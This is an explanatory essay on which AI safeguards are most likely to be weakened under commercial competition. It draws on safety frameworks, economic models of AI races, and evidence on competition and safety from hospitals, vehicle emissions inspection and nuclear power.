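# Which AI safeguards are most vulnerable to erosion under competition

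## AI safeguards, competition, and what counts as erosion

An AI safeguard is a practice, technical measure, promise or rule meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the weeks a company spends testing a model before launch, and a law that requires the company to disclose what the tests found. A few competing companies control most of the safeguards for the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models. These companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States; DeepSeek and Alibaba in China; and Mistral in France.

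Many people who study AI expect this competition to erode safeguards. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant thought market forces would push firms to release models even when they privately understood that great harm was probable. The survey also includes the opposite expectation, that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because of the backlash. Both expectations could be right about different safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can all change the outcome, so anyone who blames competition for a loss of safety has to show the effect in the particular setting.

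### Where safeguards sit in the making of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train a model on it, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model with examples and rewards until its behaviour meets their specifications. They build it into a product with a chat window, web access and other software, release the product, and then monitor and update it.

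Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended, is the least connected to this sequence. Some of it is used directly in post-training, but long-horizon research concerns future, more capable systems and is not expected to be used in current products, so no launch depends on it.

Developers hold a model's launch until it has been tested. Staff or outside specialists measure whether it can do dangerous things, and red teams (people or programs that play the attacker) try to get past its defences. Developers that publish the results usually do so in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its safety tests and safeguards. Many products have no system card. A study of thirty AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, found agent-specific system cards for four of them, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI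 bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

Misuse safeguards stop users from obtaining dangerous help. Developers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, and they add filters on what users type and what the model answers when they assemble the product. Usage limits take effect at release and set out who may use a system and for what. They may rule out weapons work or domestic surveillance, for example. If the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the model after that, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

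A promise to pause can apply at any stage, since the developer commits to stop training or hold back a release if a model becomes too dangerous for the safeguards available. Laws are imposed from outside the company and can also apply at any stage. Some of the danger arises before launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger safeguards throughout training, because developing and testing very capable models internally carries its own risks.

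Developers stack these measures so that the failure of one does limited damage, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A system can therefore lose one layer without becoming dangerous, so the number of lost safeguards does not measure harm.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's public policy on which safeguards it will apply once its models acquire particular dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had such a policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Nine also give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

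OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond the help that 2021 tools would have given. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI has applied these thresholds to hacking ability, announcing in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical ability in a new model after rating the model's predecessors High.

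Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Under the passage on thresholds, developers must describe the thresholds they use, but the law does not prescribe any. On that wording, a company cannot legally ignore its own framework but may be able to weaken it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, and noted that its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond them. Presumably it could drop those extra practices most freely.

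### The race to the bottom, among governments and among firms

The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from arguments about competition between governments. Magnuson (2020) describes the classic version in *The Race to the Middle*. An American state offers looser rules than its neighbours to attract corporations, which bring jobs and tax revenue. The neighbours loosen their rules in reply, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary wrote of a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead", referring to the state's permissive corporate law.

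Other scholars expect a race to the top. Bad managers can cheat a corporation's shareholders, and its employees dislike living in polluted cities, so a state with better rules may also attract business. Magnuson thinks states often race in neither direction and drift toward the rules most other states have, since familiar rules are easier for everyone to work with.

The evidence for a race to the bottom is thinner than the phrase's popularity suggests. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. They reasoned that a race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Where rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation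 or imitation.

Writers on AI have extended the idea from governments to companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in research and development, in which models outpace safeguards and spending on safety. Here the competitors lower their own standards rather than a legal code, and customers who switch to a rival are the equivalent of corporations that move to Delaware. In the standard example, given by Bengio and colleagues, a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. The conditions that Carruthers and Lamoreaux set for governments have rough equivalents here, though neither is met automatically. Customers or investors must actually leave for the faster or less restricted product, and the developer must cut the safeguard to keep them.

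In AI, the two races can also intensify each other. Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and a government that believes other countries are holding back on safety rules has a reason to hold back too, which removes a restraint on the companies.

### Four forms of erosion

Erosion is the removal, dilution, postponement or non-observance of a safeguard.

Removal is the simplest form of erosion. In 2024, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, pledging to develop tools for detecting AI-generated content and to assess their models for risks to elections. The accord expired at the end of that year, and *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found no effort to replace it at the 2025 Munich Security Conference.

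Dilution leaves a safeguard in place but weakens its requirements. For example, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

Postponement keeps the commitment but moves its date. Kraus cites the British government, which kept delaying its AI legislation in the first half of 2025 while publishing a plan for AI opportunities. A postponement that never ends is a removal, and it can take years to know which one has happened.

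Non-observance means that a safeguard's text stays the same but conduct doesn't follow it. *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies, 2025) reported on an assessment that found eight large AI companies failing to meet their own safety commitments. This form of erosion is the hardest for outsiders to detect because nobody announces it.

### Weaker promises and weaker practices

A developer can weaken a promise without changing its current practice. If it deletes a pledge to pause at a threshold that none of its models has come near, its engineers' work stays the same, but the pledge will no longer constrain a later decision. The reverse also happens. If a policy requires "testing" but doesn't specify how long, a company can cut its testers' time from months to days, and the policy will look as strong as before.

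The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors. In the same period, these companies published fuller safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, became weaker in some parts and stronger in others. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the framework's definitions and described its risk assessments in more detail, and in April 2026 the company added a new set of capability levels.

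The index's seven reviewers concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", and that caution also applies to the index itself. Its grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, along with a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios added that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The index is therefore good evidence that pledges changed, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents, but weaker evidence of what companies do internally.

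Another drawback of using promises as evidence is that a developer can weaken only the promises it has made. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (another Chinese developer) and Mistral had published no full safety framework when the institute graded them. A list of broken or diluted frameworks would therefore leave them out, but could include Anthropic, which received the institute's highest grade. A record of erosion compiled from documents will tend to make the most forthcoming developers look worst.

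New promises call for the same caution, because they don't show whether practice will follow. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. Later that month, six companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

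### Was it competition?

Suppose a safeguard has clearly weakened. Competition may be the reason, but developers and governments drop safeguards for other reasons too.

A dropped safeguard may have been useless. This is hard to check for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues found, there is only limited evidence on how well any current risk management practices work in the real world. A developer that drops a test as uninformative may be right, and outsiders will often have no data to dispute it.

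A company that drops a safeguard may have replaced it with a cheaper or better one. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, it said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle problems such as AI-written propaganda through its specification of how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Whether that counts as erosion depends on whether the substitutes do the same job. They probably do only part of it, because a framework threshold can block a release, whereas usage restrictions and investigations work once people already have the product.

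Safeguards may also weaken because politics has changed. Kraus attributes the retreat of democratic governments from AI safety to the second Trump administration, geopolitical competition, industry lobbying, and AI's growing record of commercial success. Only some of these are competition in the sense of a race to the bottom.

Timing can rule out some explanations. France had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but some eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Donald Trump returned to office more than a year after that, so his return cannot explain the reversal. The French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros in June 2023, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Some mixture of competition and lobbying is therefore a more likely explanation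 than American politics, but the two are hard to separate by date because O was lobbying about his company's ability to compete. For a company, a safeguard cut within weeks of a rival's release would suggest competition. Other events can easily confound this test. Anthropic's revision, for example, came during a dispute with the US Defense Department.

The developer's stated reasons are also evidence, though they are hard to interpret. A company has little to gain by admitting that it cut safety to keep up with rivals, so such an admission deserves weight. But competition is also a convenient excuse for something management wanted to do anyway. A stated reason deserves more weight if the company wrote it into its policy beforehand, or if internal documents match it, than if a spokesperson offers it after criticism.

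The best evidence would be a comparison with developers under less competitive pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If real companies behave that way, those that have fallen behind should cut safeguards first, and those with a secure lead or little commercial exposure should keep them longer. If all of them drop a safeguard together, copying or a shared cause, such as new research or a change of government, becomes more plausible. But it is hard to find a developer that is not under pressure. All four companies that retreated from their pause pledges compete with one another, so none of them can serve as a control.

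## Why competition would remove some safeguards before others

Companies under competition still have reasons to make their products safe. Buyers pay more for safe products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators penalise unsafe products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that all three incentives apply to AI companies, though apparently more weakly than in other industries. These incentives protect some safeguards much better than others, and a company under pressure from rivals would rather give up the less protected ones.

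### Where the rewards for safety run out

Buyers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues compare AI systems to aviation software, which consumers cannot evaluate directly. Waiting to see which systems fail is a bad way to judge safety when the failures are catastrophic or irreversible.

Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for someone else's protection. In 2018, for example, more than 8,000 Volkswagens were recalled over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. With AI, the harm can fall on someone other than the buyer entirely. If a court buys software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, a biased estimate hurts the defendant. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the transaction an externality.

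Liability can make the company bear part of that cost. It works badly if nobody can trace the harm to one company, as with a general loss of trust in online information. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so a developer with $5 billion to lose has the same financial reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster as a $500 billion one.

Regulation could fill these gaps, but regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and AI companies can move abroad fairly easily. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces together keep the minimum level of safety acceptable.

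Their argument depends on companies gaining an advantage from being first, and they admit that this may not happen in AI. A company that launches second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If second place is nearly as good as first, a company loses little by delaying its launch for a few weeks of testing.

### Externalities or rivalry?

Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote in an essay that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners wherever safety and performance conflict. A reader objected in the online comments that buyers often prize safety, and that makers of cars and baby products advertise it. Another commenter pointed out that carmakers took decades to include seat belts by default, and someone replied that only 2 percent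 of Ford buyers had paid $27 for them as an option.

The critic agreed that competition would probably degrade AI safety, but blamed externalities. The critic argued that safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

Dafoe replied that they meant different things by "safety". Competition will encourage safety that helps a company win, and he was concerned with the safety that doesn't also improve performance. He also described competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a company's chance of winning rises with each extra bit of investment in winning. The slope is flat in a lottery, or for a company so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It can be steep when companies are closely matched, and a company may then accept more danger, even to itself, much as bidders waste money in an auction where the losers also pay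 their bids.

Dafoe's definition is useful but nearly circular. If "safety" means whatever doesn't help a company win, competition reduces it almost by definition. The claim can be tested only if someone first decides which safeguards don't help a company win, and then looks at which ones survived.

### A rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard

The critic's point and Dafoe's fit into one calculation. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a research finding. It assumes a company that cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues often assume the same, as a worst case, though they don't find it plausible. Such a company keeps a safeguard if

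w + λ·Δp·H ≥ c + r·d

The left side is what the safeguard is worth to the company:

- w is the extra money customers pay because of the safeguard.
- λ is the liability share, the part of a harm that the company itself ends up paying for through damages, fines or lost business.
- Δp is the fall in the probability of an accident, counting deliberate misuse as an accident.
- H is the harm the accident would do.

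The right side is what the safeguard costs:

- c is the direct cost, such as staff and computing.
- r is the cost of one day's delay, including customers who go to a rival.
- d is the number of days of delay.

Suppose a company is considering a ten-day test of whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. The test costs $1 million, and customers pay nothing extra for it. It lowers the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the company would bear 5 percent of the harm. The test therefore reduces the company's expected loss from a disaster by 0.05 × 0.001 × $100 billion, or $5 million.

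The company is also considering a five-day test of whether the model gives business customers dependable answers. This test costs $2 million, and customers will pay $20 million more for a product that passes it.

| Test | Worth to the company | Cost if delay costs $0.2m a day | Cost if delay costs $1m a day | Break-even cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse test | $5m | $3m | $11m | $0.4m a day |
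| Reliability test | $20m | $3m | $7m | $3.6m a day |

When competition is weak and each day of delay costs $0.2 million, the company runs both tests. Once rivals catch up and the cost rises to $1 million a day, it drops the misuse test and keeps the reliability test. The misuse test would have spared society an expected $100 million in harm, but the company counted only $5 million of that.

The last column comes from solving the rule for r:

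break-even r = (w + λ·Δp·H − c) / d

A safeguard's break-even value is the cost per day of delay above which a company is better off dropping it. As competition raises the cost of delay, the company drops the safeguards with the lowest break-even values first. A safeguard's break-even value is low if it takes a long time, if customers won't pay for it, or if it mainly prevents harm the company won't have to pay for.

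The company may also weaken a safeguard instead of removing it. At $1 million a day, a four-day misuse test would break even if it worked as well as the ten-day version. But it would probably catch less, which would lower Δp and make even the shorter test hard to justify.

Competition can also raise w, because customers who can easily switch will leave an unreliable product sooner, so some safeguards should get stronger. It can raise c, because a researcher or chip working on safety could have been working on the next model. And it can lower Δp, because blocking a dangerous answer prevents less harm if a rival's model will give it anyway. This is the reasoning behind policies that let a developer lower its safeguards after a rival does.

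In this rule, the externality the critic describes is a liability share below 1, and the slope Dafoe describes is part of r. Neither alone would make a company drop the misuse test. A company that bore all the harm would weigh $100 million against $11 million and run the test even under strong competition. A company that bore only 5 percent of the harm would still run it if competition were weak.

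Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a similar interaction in a model of three AI companies. Each company chooses how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them would wipe out the stakes of all three. Each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds (the externality), and each improves its chance at a commercial prize by arriving earlier (the contest).

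| Gan's scenario | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Contest and externality both present | 75% |
| Externality removed, contest remains | 33% |
| Contest removed, externality remains | 12% |
| One common rule for all three companies | 6% |

The contest seems to be the larger force here, which favours Dafoe, but this result partly follows from Gan's assumptions. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. The contest also explains 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule when Gan removes the two forces in one order, but 39 percent in the other. How the forces interact is more informative than either percentage. Counting only a third of the danger makes every gain from speed, including the gain from winning the prize, look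 three times as large relative to the danger.

### Launching before a rival

The rule takes the cost of a day's delay as given. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows how that cost arises from a rival's possible actions. The paper models two companies over two periods. Each company has a product that may be unsafe, and it can either launch in the first period or spend that period on beta testing, meaning trials before public release. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. Launching a product reveals whether it is safe, and a company whose product causes harm withdraws it before the second period.

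The results depend on two further assumptions. The first is that a company that launches alone in the first period keeps more than half the market if its rival launches later. The second is that the products' risks are correlated because AI companies build on similar methods, so one product is more likely to be unsafe if the other is.

An example with invented numbers, using the paper's formulas, shows how a race can start. Suppose a company with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 2 from an unsafe one. Suppose also that the products have a 40 percent chance of being unsafe, their risks are perfectly correlated, tests are perfect, and a first mover keeps 90 percent of the market.

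- If both companies wait and test, each expects 0.30.
- If one launches early and the other waits, the early one expects 0.34 and the other 0.06.
- If both launch early, each expects 0.20.

Each company does better by launching early whatever the other does, so both launch and end up worse off than if both had waited. If the first mover keeps only 75 percent of the market, a company no longer gains by launching alone, because its expected payoff is 0.25, no more than if both waited. But if it believes its rival will launch, it expects 0.20 from launching too and 0.15 from waiting. Both companies can then launch early only because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out". If the first mover keeps only 60 percent, both wait. If this is right, how much testing survives may depend on rumours about a rival's plans as well as on what the rival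 does.

Competition can also make companies too hesitant to launch. If tests are poor and the products' risks are closely correlated, a rival's launch gives a company the best evidence about its own product. Each company then prefers to let the other go first, and neither may launch even though their joint profits would be higher if at least one did. In one analysis, for a given first-mover advantage, companies race to launch when risk is low, are too slow to launch when it is higher, and would wait with or without competition when it is higher still.

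They also work out how much of a harm a company should pay for. Let D be the harm to society, L the part the company pays, and C the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit the company makes from a safe product. A monopolist's choice of when to launch matches society's interest if

L = D / (1 + C)

In terms of the earlier rule, the right liability share is 1/(1 + C). If consumers gain as much as the company, C is 1 and the company should pay for half the harm. Full liability would make the company too cautious, because it would bear all the harm from a launch but receive only half the benefit. The 5 percent share in the misuse example would be right only if consumers gained nineteen times as much as the company.

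Even correct liability does not end the race. It makes the two companies' joint interest match society's, but each can still gain at the other's expense by launching first. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest regulating risky launches directly and weakening the first-mover advantage, for instance through public support for open models.

The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product, which isn't true of an AI model whose weights are public. It also leaves out spending on safety, so it covers safeguards that take time but not those that take money, chips or researchers.

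### More companies and a smaller share for safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

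Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but below that critical level they may also lower the risk, because developers can increase both speed and safety.

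Competition can also erode safeguards that don't delay a launch. Long-horizon alignment research uses researchers and chips that could help build the next model, and the working paper implies that this research would shrink as more competitors enter the field.

Gan agrees that more competitors make each company less willing to slow down if the industry's total danger stays fixed. If each new company adds its own danger, each may devote less to speed as more companies join, though total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated. The number of companies is therefore a better guide to total risk than to how any one company will behave.

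Forcing companies to devote more resources to safety helps less than one might expect. When Gan's model raised the share of computing power each company devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies raced harder, and the probability of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 54 percent. A law that protects one safeguard may similarly increase the pressure on others.

### Whether shared danger restrains companies

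Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that companies sometimes slow down if a disaster would ruin them all. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When this danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing at full speed no longer makes sense, and they can keep to a safe pace without government enforcement. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, because a company that speeds up builds a bigger lead before its rival notices.

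*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. On its account, a catastrophe would hit every competitor, so the risk appears in all their calculations and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, and making the catastrophe worse does not deter anyone.

The disagreement seems to be about Δp, the amount by which one company's restraint lowers the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading company controls the danger, so pausing protects its own profits. If an equally advanced rival will deploy anyway, pausing protects very little. Shared danger should therefore restrain a clear leader more than it restrains a company with equally advanced rivals, unless those rivals can all observe and respond to one another.

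Models also differ on whether one company's promise to slow down would spread. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a credible commitment to make competitors slow down too. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partially, and a small act of restraint can make them speed up if the prize is small relative to what they already have at stake. Gan concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

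### Predictions and how they could fail

These arguments lead to six predictions. Each compares safeguards that are otherwise similar.

1. **Safeguards that delay a release weaken before those that don't.** This would be wrong if developers under pressure kept long pre-release tests while cutting equally expensive measures that hold up nothing.

2. **Safeguards that customers cannot see weaken before those they can.** Developers would refute this by dropping protections that customers notice and value while keeping hidden ones that no law requires.

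3. **Safeguards for third parties weaken before those for customers.** The contrary evidence would be developers exposing paying users to more danger while maintaining protections for outsiders that cost at least as much.

4. **Liability, reputation and customer demand keep safeguards in place as competition grows.** This fails if developers cut a safeguard despite a serious prospect of lawsuits, public anger or lost sales. It also fails if those pressures rise sharply and the safeguard doesn't improve.

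5. **Erosion is worst when rivals are close.** Cuts should cluster around rivals' launches and among evenly matched developers. If they are just as common in quiet periods, or among developers with a long lead, something other than competition is probably responsible. Dafoe's slope also implies that developers who are hopelessly behind have little reason to cut, which is hard to square with the laboratory finding that participants who lagged took more risks.

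6. **Costly restraint lasts longer when it binds all the main rivals.** This would be wrong if lone promises to slow down survived the arrival of strong competitors while enforceable common rules collapsed.

The first three predictions often agree. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons delays its launch, is invisible to most customers and protects outsiders, so if developers dropped the test, their decision would fit all three predictions and wouldn't show which reason mattered. Safeguards on which the predictions differ are more informative. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons also protects outsiders, but once built it runs after launch and needn't delay the launch. If developers keep such filters while cutting tests, delay matters more than who benefits.

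Four questions place a safeguard in this scheme, and they are best answered before looking at what happened to it:

- **Delay:** how many days does the safeguard add before release, and what does a day cost while rivals are close?
- **Visibility:** would customers notice if it disappeared, or would only the company's own staff know?
- **Who is protected:** does it mainly help the people who pay for the product, or outsiders?
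- **Who pays:** if the safeguard is missing and something goes wrong, how much of the harm would the developer have to cover?

The last question is the hardest for outsiders to answer, because it depends on lawsuits nobody has brought yet and on how much money the developer would have left to pay damages.

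## Evidence from hospitals, nuclear plants, vehicle inspection and a laboratory race

Economists have studied how competition affects safety in several older industries, where they can count deaths, failed inspections or shutdowns over many years. These industries also have comparison groups, such as hospitals with few rivals nearby, or nuclear plants whose owners never had to sell power in a competitive market. AI, by contrast, has only a few leading developers and a short record.

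### Quality that buyers could not see

In 1991 the British government created an internal market in the National Health Service. Hospitals set their own prices and competed for contracts from the public bodies that paid for patients' care. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) examined how this affected waiting times, which buyers could observe. It also examined how many heart-attack patients died, as a measure of clinical quality, about which buyers had little information at the time.

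Competition between hospitals shortened waiting times, but more heart-attack patients died. Propper and colleagues concluded that competing hospitals had let quality decline where nobody was observing it.

The government promoted competition between hospitals until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it, which let researchers check whether death rates changed with the policy. In a 2003 version of the study, Propper and colleagues measured competition in three ways, all related to the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive, and followed death rates from 1991 to 1999. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. If hospitals in competitive areas had merely treated sicker patients, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to peak then.

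Over the decade, the extra heart-attack deaths linked to competition more than cancelled out the reduction that better medical technology should have brought.

This is good evidence for the prediction that safeguards customers can't see weaken first. The people who died were the hospitals' own patients, so neglect of third parties can't explain the result. But it could also be explained by the fact that someone having a heart attack doesn't compare hospitals, so a hospital would gain few emergency patients by treating them better, even if everyone knew its death rate. The 2003 version allows that hospitals may have lowered quality where demand barely responds to it and raised quality where demand responds more, in which case overall quality could even have risen.

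Publishing test results may help if an AI developer neglects a safeguard because customers can't see it, but publication alone won't help if customers wouldn't change what they buy.

The hospitals' freedom to set prices may also have mattered, since a hospital could win a contract by being cheaper. In a later round of English reforms, the government fixed prices and left hospitals to compete on quality. Competition on quality should help patients if it leads to better treatment, but it can do harm where customers prefer a weaker safeguard.

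### When customers want a weaker safeguard

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. Drivers want their cars to pass, though the public would prefer that dirty cars fail. Garages can't compete on the price of the test, but a driver who passes may come back for servicing and repairs, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year to the garage.

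In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28,001,355 vehicle tests at 11,423 New York facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, with each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increasing leniency by less than the one before. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. These findings meet both conditions for a race to the bottom among companies.

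Bennett and colleagues used New York's two kinds of vehicle test to check whether cleaner cars in areas with many garages could explain their findings. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which mechanics could cheat by making temporary adjustments or by secretly testing a different car. From 2004, newer cars had their onboard computers checked instead. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which cleaner cars would not explain.

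Cheating was probably common. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Those figures include fraudulent passes that would have happened without competition.

New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by inspecting more leniently. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. If AI developers behave similarly, a new company trying to win customers may loosen its standards before the market leader does.

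New York law already prohibited this leniency, but the state could not watch every test. The safeguard therefore eroded through non-observance.

The closest parallel in AI is an outside evaluator that a developer pays to test its model. If evaluators compete for developers' business, a developer can choose a lenient one, a practice accountants call audit shopping. Competition seems to have had a similar effect on bond ratings, which became more generous after a third agency entered the market, according to research cited by Bennett and colleagues.

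Vehicle inspection is a weaker parallel for misuse safeguards, because nearly every driver wants to pass an emissions test but very few AI customers want help with a biological weapon. Ordinary customers would push a developer to weaken its filters mainly if the filters also blocked legitimate requests.

Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect when a car was probably being tested in a laboratory and change how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fierce competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by how many similar models buyers could choose instead.

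Other research finds that competition reduces misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in the market afterwards, but the effect was significant only for those facing competition.

These findings can be reconciled with the New York results. When customers know about misconduct and object to it, competition lets them punish it by going elsewhere. A driver whose polluting car passes inspection knows about the misconduct but benefits from it. So competition may strengthen the effect of reputation on safeguards that customers value, while weakening safeguards that inconvenience them.

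### When an accident also stops production

Until the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities owned America's commercial nuclear reactors. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) explains that under this kind of regulation, a monopoly can earn its profit from the capital it has invested, however efficiently it operates. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety.

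Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as better equipment, that affect both groups alike.

Safety seemed to improve after the sales. In a summary of the research, Hausman reported reductions in:

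- unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, known as initiating events
- fires
- serious enforcement actions
- workers' exposure to radiation

The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers found that the plants' electricity generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, adding more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Malfunctions often shut a reactor down, so good maintenance can raise both safety and output. Once built, a reactor costs much less to run than the fossil-fuel plants it competes with, so each hour of operation has historically earned a large profit. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose $960,000 in revenue for each day it is shut. The regulated utilities had less to gain from avoiding shutdowns because regulators set their prices to cover their costs.

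The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with its methods and data. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result suggests only that safety may not have improved, not that competition made it worse.

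A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked for similar problems in American aviation and rail and in British nuclear power. It found no evidence that deregulation causes widespread safety lapses, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and air and rail had better long-term safety records after deregulation. These findings are evidence against any general claim that competition erodes safety.

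Even so, Hausman thinks the result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep running a plant after a fault and lose no sales. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because the plant has few future profits left to protect.

The evidence is weakest on catastrophes. A few years of data are too little to measure the probability of a meltdown directly, so Hausman had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of smaller incidents. Owners also have weaker incentives to prevent a catastrophic accident, because the law limits their liability and they bear a smaller share of the losses than they would in an ordinary shutdown.

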